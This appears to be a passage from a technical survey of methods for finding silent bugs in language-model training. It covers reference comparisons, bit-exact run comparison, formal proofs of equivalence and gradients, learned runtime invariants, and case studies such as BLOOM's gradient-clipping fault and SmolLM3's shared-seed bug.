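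TTrace sets the tolerances by running the single-processor program twice, the second time with random changes to the input, each about as large as a rounding error. The resulting change in each array shows how much the network amplifies such errors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the expected error in the forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The proof covers networks with newly initialised weights, so it may not hold for a trained model that amplifies small changes more strongly. Plumbline avoids this assumption by measuring noise with the released weights.

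Once TTrace finds a difference, it can give every part of the network fresh inputs that are identical in both programs. An error in one part then can't spread to the next, so only the faulty part still differs.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the team reproduced from the issue lists of Megatron-LM (NVIDIA's framework for distributed training) and a related library. It also found 3 new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. The team plotted the errors for two bugs, and these were about 100 times the relative rounding error of bfloat16, while errors from ordinary rounding were about equal to it. This gap is much wider than the one between 3.44 and 4.35 in Plumbline's calibration, but two bugs are too few to show how small an error from a real bug can be.

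One of the known bugs made the program select the wrong word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, when it divided them among processors. The loss took more than 4,000 steps to differ from the correct run by 3%, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training on the single processor. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers, but the later layers removed most of it, which helps explain why the loss changed so little.

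TTrace tests whether dividing the work changes the result, so it can miss a fault in code that both versions share. For example, if both versions load gpt-oss-20b with the same transposed matrices, their results will agree. Wen and colleagues make this point about several systems that compare one setting or run of a framework with another. For new model code, they take their references from the official release instead.

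### Where references run out

A new design may have no trusted reference. When Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, nobody had published a Hugging Face implementation of it, so Plumbline could not check the gradients of its layers. The release included code for running the model, but that covers only the forward pass. They could compare each setting with the framework's unchanged recipe, but this would miss a mistake in the new layers because it would affect both. A team that invents its own layer has the same problem and has to write a separate reference for it.

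References can also have bugs. The reference for the one-step check is usually a model's Hugging Face code. Gwardys found three models in that library whose outputs did not depend on the padding mask. A mismatch shows only that the two programs differ, so someone still has to find out which one is wrong. If the framework runs the same Hugging Face code as the reference, a bug in that code will not cause a mismatch.

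The programs may also share PyTorch itself. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and according to Wen and colleagues, comparing results on CPUs and GPUs missed 30 of them. The risk to training is probably smaller than these counts suggest, since only 4 of the 31 were classed as wrong outputs and 7 were wrong messages. But running the reference on a different type of processor doesn't make it fully independent.

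A trusted reference may not match what the team wants. Plumbline's reference for the loss gives every token equal weight, so a team that wants every answer to have equal weight would need a different one.

Finally, some faults appear only with the full model or in a long run. Plumbline's one-step check uses only the first layers, so it can't detect faults that depend on the model's full depth, on memory running short, or on processors gradually diverging. TTrace needs a reference that fits on one processor, which rules out the largest models unless the team moves some of the work to ordinary memory or divides the model using a method the team has already verified. Small tests can still reproduce some failures seen in large runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on eight machines, Plumbline reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, because the length of the texts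 had caused it.

Slow numerical faults are harder to catch this way. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a sudden explosion of the loss to rounding errors in a fast attention program. The errors tended to go in the same direction. If 10,000 equal errors go in random directions, they typically add up to about 100 times one error, but if they all go in the same direction, they add up to 10,000 times one error. Each error may be small enough to pass a one-step check, because the tolerance has to allow for ordinary rounding. A mathematically equivalent change to the attention calculation removed this bias, and a small language model then trained stably for 600,000 steps. Plumbline's test runs on each type of data last 100 steps, and so far Plumbline has no reference for how the loss should develop over a whole run.

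## Second implementations and formal proofs of equivalence

A team with no reference for a whole run can create one by training twice, with two programs or two configurations that should compute the same thing. Their agreement means more when the comparison is stricter. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system at ByteDance and distinguishes three strengths of agreement.

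The weakest form of agreement between two implementations is similar behaviour, such as matching accuracy or loss curves. Two runs can have the same accuracy while their gradients differ, so this comparison can miss any fault that training compensates for.

The next is numerical closeness, where the team compares tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between parts of the network, and accepts differences below a tolerance, as in the one-step checks of the previous section. But one tolerance rarely suits every tensor. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but serious in a constant that rescales a whole layer. An error measure for a whole tensor can also hide a local fault. If a fault doubles 3 out of 3 million equally large gradient values, the relative error is √(3/3,000,000), or 0.1%, which most tolerances would allow.

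The strictest way to compare two training runs is bit-for-bit equality, where every stored number must be identical. It catches even small differences that a tolerance would allow, and the first tensor that differs shows where the runs diverged. However, two runs with the same fault will still match exactly.

### Making exact comparison possible

Two correct runs rarely match to the last bit, partly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In single precision, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

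OpGuard removes the variation unrelated to correctness. It fixes the random seeds, the order of the examples and the order in which processors combine their results, and it selects library routines that always add in the same order. If the comparison starts from a checkpoint, it also restores the optimizer's state, the position in the data and the random number generators.

It does not control the timing of custom GPU code. Zhou and colleagues argue that correct code should produce the same bits whatever the timing, so they treat any remaining difference as a sign of a fault. This standard is stricter than many teams' specifications because it also rules out code that adds numbers in a varying order but is always correct to within rounding error.

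Splitting layers across different numbers of processors changes the order of addition, which can prevent two runs' results from matching exactly. OpGuard therefore has a mode in which every processor does the full calculation. The results can then match exactly, but this mode skips the code that normally divides the layers, so the comparison can't show that this code is correct.

Saving every tensor would make training about 3,000 times slower. OpGuard instead reduces each tensor to a 32-bit fingerprint, in which each bit records whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Changing a single bit of the tensor always changes the fingerprint, but reordering its rows does not. OpGuard would therefore have missed the GCViT fault at first, because the correct and faulty lists contain the same queries in a different order. The outputs of the next operation would have differed,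 because it combines each query with a particular window.

OpGuard matches the operations in the two runs and reports the first one whose fingerprints differ. Training takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long with OpGuard in its usual mode, and 1.8 to 1.95 times as long when OpGuard checks every operation.

### A five-day search and 19 other failures

In one failure at ByteDance, an alert reported unusual gradients more than 3,000 steps into a run on about a thousand GPUs. Experts spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping components, and made no progress.

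The cause was a race condition (a fault where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) in the code that computes gradients for the word embeddings. It occasionally corrupted a few rows of numbers on one GPU. The damaged run's loss was identical to a correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081, when the loss was about 4.5. No one would notice a difference that small on a loss curve, and by the time the curves separated visibly, most of the GPUs held wrong values. The experts had also been searching the forward pass, where the symptom appeared, but the damage had occurred in the previous step's gradient calculation.

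When the bug reappeared in another run, engineers traced it with OpGuard in about 15 minutes. The version they used did not yet cover the faulty gradient code, so it flagged the next operation that read the damaged weights. The bug had been in PyTorch for seven years.

Zhou and colleagues report on all 20 production failures that engineers had referred to them. For the 11 with reliable time records, the engineers needed between 4 hours and 14 days without OpGuard and 5 to 30 minutes with it. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the times without OpGuard run from the opening of a ticket to a proposed fix, while the times with it are the engineers' estimates of how long they spent inspecting its results and exclude the time needed to repeat the training.

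The choice of reference run determined which faults the engineers could find:

| Failing run compared with | Failures | Examples of causes |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the same code | 9 | Race conditions, defective processors |
| The same code with one setting changed | 5 | A missing transpose, a validation step that overwrote training data in memory |
| An earlier stable version | 2 | A wrong assumption about memory layout |
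| A different training program | 4 | Padding with a non-zero embedding |

Repeating the same code exposes only faults whose effects vary between runs. Any other fault needs a reference that differs in the faulty part.

A mismatch can also occur when neither run is wrong. In two of the four comparisons with a different program, the mismatch arose because the programs rounded at different points or their versions of AdamW added numbers differently. Unless the specification settles such details, both programs may be correct. When engineers first use OpGuard on a new model, they also have to dismiss 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as values in padding that nothing reads.

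OpGuard became much less precise when the team removed the controls on randomness and accepted differences of up to 0.001. It then identified the same operation as before in only 7 of the 20 failures. The team also tried TTrace, the tolerance-based checker from the previous section, which flagged 11 of the 20. The test was not ideal for TTrace, which expects a single-processor reference. Only 4 of the failures had one, so the team supplied substitutes for the rest.

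OpGuard also has a mode that monitors long runs for hardware errors. It has found 21 machines that silently corrupted data after passing their manufacturers' health checks. A setup can therefore produce wrong results even when its code is correct. Repeating a run on fewer machines may not reveal the fault. One failure on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the defective machine was not among them.

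### One specification, two frameworks

Comparing a training program with an independently written one can expose mistakes that recur every time the first program is run. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on 168,574 medical questions and answers in both PyTorch and numbat, a framework they wrote from scratch in the programming language Zig. Both programs used the same configuration file, which fixed the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, numerical precision and evaluation examples. Training adjusted about 10 million added weights and left the original ones frozen.

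The comparison covered four levels: individual calculations, the loaded weights, the exact tokens made from each example, and the loss during training. Before any training, the two programs' held-out losses matched to six decimal places, at 3.672389. A wrongly loaded matrix or a missing layer in one program would almost certainly have changed its loss. But this check could not cover gradients or the optimizer, because the programs had not used them yet.

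The programs then trained for about 10,500 steps and were evaluated 42 times. Their held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average and by at most 0.316%. The typical size of their gradients agreed to within 0.1%.

Tran and Dang acknowledge that they can't tell whether a gap of 0.134% is small, because they used one seed and never measured how much repeated runs of the same program differ. The gap would be unremarkable if repeats differed by 0.2%, but would suggest a fault if they differed by 0.02%. As a rough guide, two separately written training loops that they also ran with numbat's calculations differed from PyTorch by 0.060% and 0.151% on average. All three numbat runs used the same basic arithmetic, so differences of this size can come from other causes, such as how each program groups its batches.

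They also interpret the differences as unbiased because the sign changed 12 times, but this is weak evidence. If each evaluation had been an independent coin toss, the sign would have changed about 20 times. The loss from numbat was also lower by 0.078% on average, which would be 3.7 standard errors from zero if the evaluations were independent. They aren't, because each one measures a slightly later version of the same two models, so these numbers neither prove nor rule out a systematic difference.

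The numbat run also had a known flaw. It stopped at step 8,912 and resumed without AdamW's running averages, because the program had not saved them. The learning rate had fallen to about 6% of its peak by then, which probably limited the damage. The final losses were still within 0.16% of each other, so comparing final losses evidently can't be relied on to detect this kind of fault.

### The wrong chat template

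Comparing the two implementations exposed 17 faults. The one that affected the trained model most was in the data, where one program had used a generic chat template instead of the one Qwen3 had learned, which includes an empty reasoning block before the final answer. Correcting this changed the held-out loss by 0.15. The faulty run's training metrics had all looked healthy, and without the other program as a reference, nobody would have known that its loss was 5.8% too high.

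Two arithmetic faults, a misplaced set of added weights and an error in the gradient of a matrix multiplication, together changed the loss by 0.0003, one five-hundredth as much. That ratio comes from a single project, and Tran and Dang warn against reading too much into it. The programs' final average difference of 0.134% is about 0.003 in loss, roughly ten times the effect of the two arithmetic faults, so their agreement does not rule out further faults this small.

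The faults also varied in kind. Five caused outright failures, such as running out of memory, so they were not silent. Some only slowed training, and one was in the evaluation code. Most of the faults that the paper describes in detail appear to have been in numbat or in programs written for it. A team that writes a second implementation to check an established one will probably spend much of its time debugging the new one.

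A table in the paper lists which observation exposed each fault, but Tran and Dang reconstructed it from their development records. They fixed faults in a particular order, and a later observation might have exposed the same fault if it had come first. For 7 of the 17 faults, the table lists none of the five kinds of observation. The table therefore can't provide detection rates like those from Gwardys's fault injection. Tran and Dang say the most valuable extension of their study would be to put each fault back and try every check on it.

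Their practical advice doesn't depend on the table. They recommend comparing the untrained model's loss in both programs, which takes minutes, and then comparing the tokens for a handful of examples. It makes sense to let each program prepare its own data for the first check, because the comparison won't detect a wrong template if both receive the same ready-made tokens.

Running the second implementation took about as long as running the first. In a rough comparison with one timed run each, PyTorch took 4.6 seconds per step and numbat took 4.1. These figures exclude the work of writing a second framework.

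### Why two implementations can agree and both be wrong

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written from one specification at two universities and ran a million tests on them. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. Tran and Dang cite this result as a reason not to assume that a second implementation is independent.

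Agreement between two implementations is much weaker evidence of correctness when they are likely to share mistakes. Suppose a correct setup matches a second implementation 90% of the time, and the team starts out 50% confident in its setup. If a faulty setup would match only 1% of the time, agreement raises the team's confidence to 99%. If the second implementation often has the same fault, so that a faulty setup matches 30% of the time, agreement raises the team's confidence only to 75%.

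Programmers can make the same mistake because the specification is ambiguous, a step is easy to get wrong, or they copied from the same source. In the study of Qwen3-0.6B, both programs read the same configuration file and the same questions, so an unsuitable learning rate or a wrong answer in the data would have affected both. Tran and Dang also ran numbat from six programming languages, but they point out that this tested the arithmetic only once, since every version called the same numerical code. The other languages could test only the surrounding software, such as memory management.

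Running one program on two types of processor gives even less independence. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* confirms that comparing CPU and GPU results could not detect 30 of the 31 silent PyTorch bugs it reports. At least 23 of the 31 had existed for more than three years. One of them is in a function that manages a global setting. If such a function behaves wrongly on both processors, their results will agree.

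The figure of 30 out of 31 is not a general miss rate for the CPU–GPU comparison, because the tool that found the bugs was designed to look for more than differences between processors. Earlier tools had already used this comparison, so developers may have fixed many of the bugs it can detect.

### What a proof adds

A comparison of runs covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof covers every input in its statement. The gradient accumulation error shows the difference. Suppose two micro-batches contain n₁ and n₂ tokens and have mean losses of m₁ and m₂. The correct loss is (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂), and the faulty program computes (m₁ + m₂) / 2. The faulty loss minus the correct one is

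(m₁ − m₂)(n₂ − n₁) / (2(n₁ + n₂))

With the figures from the first section, the difference between the two losses is (4 − 2) × (90 − 10) / 200 = 0.8. The difference is zero if the micro-batches have equal numbers of tokens, so a thousand tests on texts of equal length would all pass. Someone trying to prove that the two losses are always equal would arrive at this expression and see when they differ.

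TrainVerify and Scalify search for proofs of this kind automatically. Both start from a logical model, which describes the calculation as a single processor would do it, and try to prove that a distributed plan computes the same function. They work on computational graphs, which list the operations and where each one's inputs come from.

TrainVerify, by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), checks plans for training. It translates the tensors and operations into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. If no input can make the two graphs give different outputs, the plan is equivalent to the logical model. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* that this takes days for the largest models, such as Llama-3.1-405B, and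 that TrainVerify has to shrink the tensors to make the problem manageable, which relies on an assumption of linearity. They built the rival system Scalify, so their account may not be neutral.

### How Scalify works

Scalify avoids most of the solver's work by using rules about tensors that several processors share. Suppose the logical model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. In the distributed plan, one processor holds the first two weights and inputs and another holds the last two. The proof then goes as follows:

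1. Scalify records that the weights and inputs are split between the processors in the same way.
2. One rule states that multiplying tensors split like this gives each processor a partial sum, here w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and w₃x₃ + w₄x₄.
3. Another rule states that adding the partial sums across processors gives the complete result.
4. Scalify places the distributed result in the same equivalence class as the logical one, meaning that it has proved them equal for all weights and inputs.

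If the plan omits the addition in step 3, the next operation receives partial sums instead of complete sums. No rule applies to that operation, so Scalify reports it. For large models, Scalify divides the graphs into layers and reuses its results for layers with the same structure as earlier ones.

Zulkifli and colleagues verified Llama-3.1-405B in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core computer. The time depended on the number of layers but hardly on the size of the tensors or the number of processors. Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the team had recreated, and the other two arose outside the graphs. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software.

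All of these tests used inference graphs, which describe how a trained model computes its outputs, because the team's tools could export only those. Zulkifli and colleagues say the method applies equally to training but have not demonstrated this. The double sum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash was in the gradient calculation, so the model's inference graph would not have contained it.

Scalify is designed to be sound but not complete. If its rules are correct, it never approves a plan that differs from the logical model, but it may fail to prove that a correct plan is equivalent. A failed proof is therefore a reason to investigate but does not establish a bug. A successful proof covers only one plan, so the team has to repeat it after changing how it divides the work. Each proof takes a few minutes, so repeating it is practical.

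Some checkers mix proof with testing. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a system that compares inference graphs from Hugging Face's Transformers with those from vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Emerge runs both versions, looks for matching intermediate values and proposes rules that would explain the matches. It proves simple rules with a solver, but it can only test rules about specialised GPU routines on random inputs, because it can't analyse how those routines work. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that developers confirmed. A result of "equivalent" may rest partly on random tests, so a user who wants a proof needs to check how Emerge validated each rule.

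### Proving that the gradients are right

Scalify and TrainVerify would accept a wrong gradient if the two graphs they compare both contained it. Two other projects prove that gradient code matches the mathematical definition of a gradient. Without such a proof, a team could check the match only at selected points, using finite differences.

The first was Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) describe in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also express theorems and check proofs. Their introductory example is the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), whose gradient is eˣ / (1 + eˣ). If a programmer typed 1 / (1 + eˣ) instead, a finite-difference check at x = 0 would pass, because both formulas give 0.5 there. In Lean, the programmer would have to prove that the two formulas are equal for every x. This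 is impossible, and the unprovable equation shows what the code should have returned.

Certigrad's main theorem is about networks that make random choices while computing their loss, so that the gradient varies from one calculation to the next. It states that

average of the program's gradients = gradient of the average loss

The theorem shows that the program's gradients are unbiased, but it doesn't cover their variance or the optimizer that uses them. Selsam and colleagues trained an image model with Certigrad and found its performance comparable to that of the same model in TensorFlow, a standard framework. The proof doesn't slow training, because Lean checks it only once, during development.

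TorchLean (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent Lean framework with an interface similar to PyTorch's. Its gradient theorem applies to any graph built from supported operations. If the derivative rule for each operation is correct, the program that combines these rules returns the correct gradient for the whole graph.

A program can combine the rules incorrectly when one value feeds into several operations. For x² + 3x at x = 2, the first term contributes 4 to the gradient and the second contributes 3, so the gradient is 7. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 3. The theorem rules out this error for every supported graph, regardless of size. Functions with kinks, such as ReLU at zero, need extra conditions because they have no ordinary derivative at the kink.

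TorchLean also makes the shape of a tensor part of its type, so a program that combines incompatible shapes will not compile. This check would not have caught the transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b, because they were square and transposing them did not change their shape.

### What each theorem assumes

| System | What it proves | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | A distributed training plan computes the same function as the logical model | The logical model and the code that carries out the plan |
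| Scalify | A distributed graph computes the same function as the logical one, so far only for inference | The logical graph, the rules, and the records of how processors share the inputs |
| Certigrad | Gradients are correct on average | Basic facts about real numbers and gradients, and a library for matrix calculations |
| TorchLean | Gradients are correct for supported graphs | The code that runs on GPUs, and the arithmetic of the hardware |

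The gradient theorems in Certigrad and TorchLean and the analysis in TrainVerify all assume real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Scalify's rule for partial sums also holds exactly only for real numbers, because splitting a sum changes how a computer rounds it. A program can satisfy all these theorems and still lose updates to rounding, as happened to 92% of the sampled updates in the bfloat16 case from the previous section.

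TorchLean includes a separate model of single-precision arithmetic and a proof that the model's basic operations round correctly as long as no result is too large to represent. Applying this proof to a particular processor requires assuming that the processor behaves like the model. Computing with the model is also very slow. In a task that involved designing a control network, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with the model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

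The trusted code matters because it does much of the calculation. Certigrad uses the Eigen library for matrix operations, and Selsam and colleagues state that their theorem holds for the running program only if Eigen's operations are equivalent to the ones they proved correct. In TorchLean, George and colleagues specify what each GPU routine should compute. They record a routine's correctness as an assumption if they have only tested it against that specification. Certigrad also assumes standard mathematical facts instead of proving them, and Selsam and colleagues warn that a single false one could make it possible to prove anything.

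At least 9 of the 20 ByteDance failures came from race conditions, GPU code that gave varying results, or defective processors. A proof about the computational graph would not have revealed them, because the graph could have been correct in every case. Zulkifli and colleagues write at one point that verification rules out software bugs as the cause of poor performance, but this contradicts their list of limitations, which includes race conditions and errors that occur before the program builds the graph.

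A proof also can't show that the specification is what the team wanted. If the specification gives every answer equal weight when the team wanted equal weight for every token, the program can compute the specified loss and its gradient correctly and still train the wrong model. The theorems in these four systems cover only what happens after text has become tokens, so they would not have caught the wrong chat template in the Qwen3-0.6B study, which did more damage than the arithmetic faults.

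## Checks while the run is under way

A setup can pass every check before launch and still go wrong once it runs for weeks on hundreds of processors. During the run, a team can check training invariants, which are rules that must hold at every step, and compare the run's progress with a forecast. Checking invariants would have exposed a fault in the language model BLOOM that the loss did not show.

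### BLOOM: four copies that should have been one

BigScience (2022), a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, began training BLOOM on 11 March 2022. The model has 176 billion weights, and the run used 384 processors.

A model this large needs tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's weight arrays into pieces held by different workers. BLOOM used groups of four workers. The normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, are too small to be worth splitting, so each of the four workers kept a full copy. The copies stay identical only if all four workers apply the same updates.

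The fault was in gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update:

1. The program computes the norm of the whole gradient. BLOOM's limit was 1, so if the norm is 2.5, the program should multiply every gradient by 0.4.
2. The four copies of a normalisation layer should count only once towards the norm, so the code that collects gradients for this purpose has to skip three of them.
3. The code wrongly skipped those three copies when it scaled the gradients. The first worker's copy received 0.4 times its gradient, and the other three received the full gradient.
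4. The optimizer therefore moved the first copy differently from the others, and the copies drifted apart.

The drift was slow because AdamW nearly cancels any constant scaling of a gradient, so only changes in the clipping factor from step to step had much effect. If a weight's gradient has long been 1 and clipping reduces it to 0.4 in one copy for one step, AdamW with BLOOM's settings then moves that copy about 4% less than the others. At the peak learning rate of 0.00006, the difference is 0.0000024.

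The loss looked normal because the program measured it on the running model, which had four slightly different copies of each normalisation layer, and training had adjusted the other weights to suit them. The harm appears when someone merges the pieces into a single model, which keeps only one copy of each layer. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced the fault in a small language model. Merging raised its validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000.

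### How long the repair took

Jiang and colleagues report that the fault went unnoticed for ten days, and that the developers found it by luck while investigating another error. Their accounts of how long the repair took differ. One part of the paper gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair, and another gives nine further days for merging the weights and limiting the damage. Their slides give four days.

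The project's code history best matches the slides, if the ten days began at launch. In *Sync layer norm*, contributor thomasw21 (2022) proposed a workaround on 24 March, 13 days after launch, that averaged the four copies whenever the model used them. The next day, thomasw21 wrote about restarting the training.

Its first version had a serious bug. The function that added up the copies also wrote the total back into the weights, which would have made them about four times larger at every forward pass. A test run crashed on an assertion in the optimizer, a line that stops the program unless the gradient norm is above zero. After the contributors made the function work on a temporary copy, the test got past the assertion.

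The optimizer was only about two months old. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, Olatunji Ruwase of the DeepSpeed team developed it in January 2022 for bfloat16 training. The permanent fix appears to be a later DeepSpeed change whose description includes "Also clip all tp rank parameters".

### Choosing what to compare

After every step, all copies of a weight must be identical, a rule that BLOOM's run broke. The workers can check this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of an array. OpGuard uses similar fingerprints, but its comparisons need a second run and this check does not.

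The workers should hash the single-precision master copies of the weights, because a check on the copies rounded to bfloat16 could pass for many steps after the fault began. Near 1, where normalisation weights usually start, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so two master copies that differ by 0.0000024 will almost always round to the same number.

A more obvious check would require the gradient norm to be at most 1 after clipping. A correct norm counts only one copy of each normalisation layer, so if the tester had used the first worker's copy, which the program had clipped properly, the check would have missed the fault.

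The same kind of comparison works on gradients. A later DeepSpeed bug report describes another bug in the bfloat16 optimizer, which left the last micro-batch's gradient out of the average across workers. The report includes a short script that runs two workers and prints the norm of each one's accumulated gradient just before the optimizer step. The two norms differ in the faulty version and match in the repaired one.

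Equal copies can still be wrong. The double sum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave every worker the same inflated gradient, so comparing the workers would not have revealed the error. The comparison can also miss a defective processor, because averaging spreads its wrong gradient equally to all the copies.

### TrainCheck: learning the rules from working programs

A team can write a few rules by hand, but faults can come from almost anywhere. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, 70 of them from the issue lists of software projects, and sorted them by location:

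| Where the cause was | Share of the 88 errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
| Training framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Elsewhere | 4% |

About two-thirds of these errors were outside the user's code, so reviewing that code would not have found them. The share is probably different in everyday training, because the team searched for reports with words like "silent" and kept only well-documented cases with a clear diagnosis. Mistakes that people fix in their own scripts without telling anyone are likely underrepresented.

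Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to learn rules automatically. It works in four stages.

First, it records traces of programs believed to be correct, such as official tutorials. A trace lists the functions the program called, with their inputs and outputs, and every change to the model and optimizer. It stores a hash of each array instead of the array itself. Each entry also includes its context, such as the training step and the worker's number.

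Second, TrainCheck proposes rules by filling in templates. It has five main ones:

| Template | Example of a rule | Fault that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Two values stay equal | Copies of a normalisation layer match on all workers | BLOOM's clipping fault |
| One event happens during another | An optimizer step changes the model's weights | The optimizer has an outdated list of weights |
| Calls happen in a fixed order | The program clears old gradients before computing new ones | The training loop never clears them |
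| A function's inputs always match, or always differ, between calls | Each data-loading worker gets its own seed | All workers produce the same data |
| A function's output meets a condition | An image processor returns as many images as it receives | The processor returns only the first image in each batch |

Third, TrainCheck looks for the conditions under which each proposed rule holds. Suppose a trace contains a normalisation weight on worker 0, the same weight on worker 1, and a piece of a split array on worker 1. The proposed rule, that two weight arrays are equal, holds for the two copies of the normalisation weight and fails for both pairs that include the split piece. TrainCheck lists the conditions that the passing pair meets: the arrays are on different workers, neither is marked as split, and both are on a GPU. It drops the GPU condition because the failing pairs meet it too.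 The other two conditions together separate the passing pair from the failing ones, so TrainCheck adds them to the rule. If no conditions separate the pairs, it discards the rule.

This stage matters because a rule can be important even if it rarely holds. In the traces behind the BLOOM rule, 38 pairs of arrays differed for every pair that was equal, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded that rule.

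Finally, TrainCheck monitors the new run, recording only what the chosen rules need. The example programs can be much smaller than the run being monitored. TrainCheck learned the BLOOM rule, for instance, from a two-GPU run with a different optimizer that did not have the fault.

### How well the learned rules worked

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, 6 from their survey and 14 new ones. It detected 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. In the BLOOM reproduction, the faulty clipping first took effect at step 2, and TrainCheck reported it at step 3. Its reports identified the exact cause for 10 of the 18 errors and came close for the other 8.

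The team also tried detectors that look for spikes, stalled progress or unusual values in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm. Together, the detectors caught 2 of the 20 errors, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. An alarm did not count if the detector also raised it on the repaired program. This ruled out many alarms, because a rapidly falling loss can also look unusual.

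TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the program miscounted the total number of steps and ended training early. In the other, it damaged weights while saving a checkpoint. These faults were in ordinary Python numbers or a function's temporary variables, which TrainCheck does not track. A team needs a separate check for saving and loading, such as the bit-by-bit comparison described earlier.

The result of 18 out of 20 also depends on having suitable examples. The team measured how often TrainCheck would still detect those 18 errors with rules from other programs:

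| Source of the rules | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the same program with other settings | 91% |
| Two similar programs | 82% |
| Five random tutorials for the same software | 76% |

One fault involved a model with expert networks, and only 1 of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model. TrainCheck can't learn a rule about code that none of its examples run. This is a drawback for teams with a new design, because they have the fewest working programs for TrainCheck to learn from.

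TrainCheck also helped diagnose 6 new bugs. The team started from open bug reports with unknown causes, so users had already noticed that something was wrong. In one case, a model had stopped learning after its user adapted the program to several processors. TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, and 52 of them were relevant. Most of these showed that the optimizer never updated anything, because the user had created it before the program replaced the model's weights with a new set. The other 48 were false alarms, including 26 reported because the program never called ReLU, which the example model used but this one did not.

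False alarms were less common in tests on 63 programs without known bugs. The rate was below 2% when the rules were learned from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. If these rates are the share of rules that fail wrongly, a 2% rate would mean 60 false alarms in a single healthy run, because six examples produce about 3,000 rules. The team narrowed these down to 100 important rules, for which 2% would be 2 false alarms.

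According to the paper, checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small models took up to 1.6 times as long. The slides give an upper limit of 11% for realistic workloads. Even an 11% slowdown is small compared with repeating a run like BLOOM's, which lasted three and a half months.

TrainCheck has some limitations that adding rules can't fix. It interferes with PyTorch's compiler, which many teams use for speed, and it can't inspect the internals of code written in languages other than Python. Hashes show only whether two arrays are equal, so a rule can't test whether a gradient has the right size. The gradient accumulation error from the first section would probably pass, because the program makes the expected calls in the expected order and every worker ends up with the same wrong weights.

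### SmolLM3: a trillion tokens before the restart

Even when no rule covers a fault, a team that knows how fast its model should learn may notice that it is learning too slowly. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, it could compare the model with its predecessor, SmolLM2, which had at most 1.7 billion. The larger model should have been ahead at the same stage of training, but it did worse than SmolLM2's results had led the team to expect.

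Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the team restarted the run after a trillion tokens, about 9% of the 11 trillion planned. It also mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, where all the workers had used the same random seed.

A shared seed matters because each worker fills its own piece of a weight array with random numbers. If two workers use the same seed, pieces of the same shape start out identical. Suppose a layer has 8,000 units, half on each worker, and the program adds their contributions together. Each unit on the first worker then has a duplicate on the second, with the same input and output weights. The two compute the same value and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical after every update. The layer can therefore compute only what a layer of 4,000 units could. In a real model the damage may be smaller, because anything that treats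 the two halves differently lets the duplicates diverge.

When a model has this fault, its loss still falls and its benchmark scores still rise, as they would for a smaller model without the fault. A team with no earlier model to compare it with could easily have accepted the result.

Most of the earlier checks would have missed this fault too. The starting loss would be close to its expected value, and a model with duplicated units can memorise a small batch. TTrace gives the split and single-processor models the same weights, so it doesn't test how the program creates weights.

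To isolate a fault like this, a team can take a model small enough for one processor and train it twice with the same data and settings, once whole and once split between two workers. If only the split model learns too slowly, the fault is probably in the tensor-parallel code. The team can then compare the two models part by part, starting with their initial weights.

Once somebody knows about the fault, a simple check can catch it before the first training step. The check tests that pieces of a randomly initialised array differ between workers, which is the opposite of the BLOOM rule. It should skip arrays that are meant to start at all zeros or all ones.

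### Forecasting the loss

A single predecessor gives only a rough expectation. A team can get a number by training several small models and extending the trend to the large one. In language models, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute increases:

loss = a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, and the team finds a and b from the small runs. Such a formula is called a scaling law.

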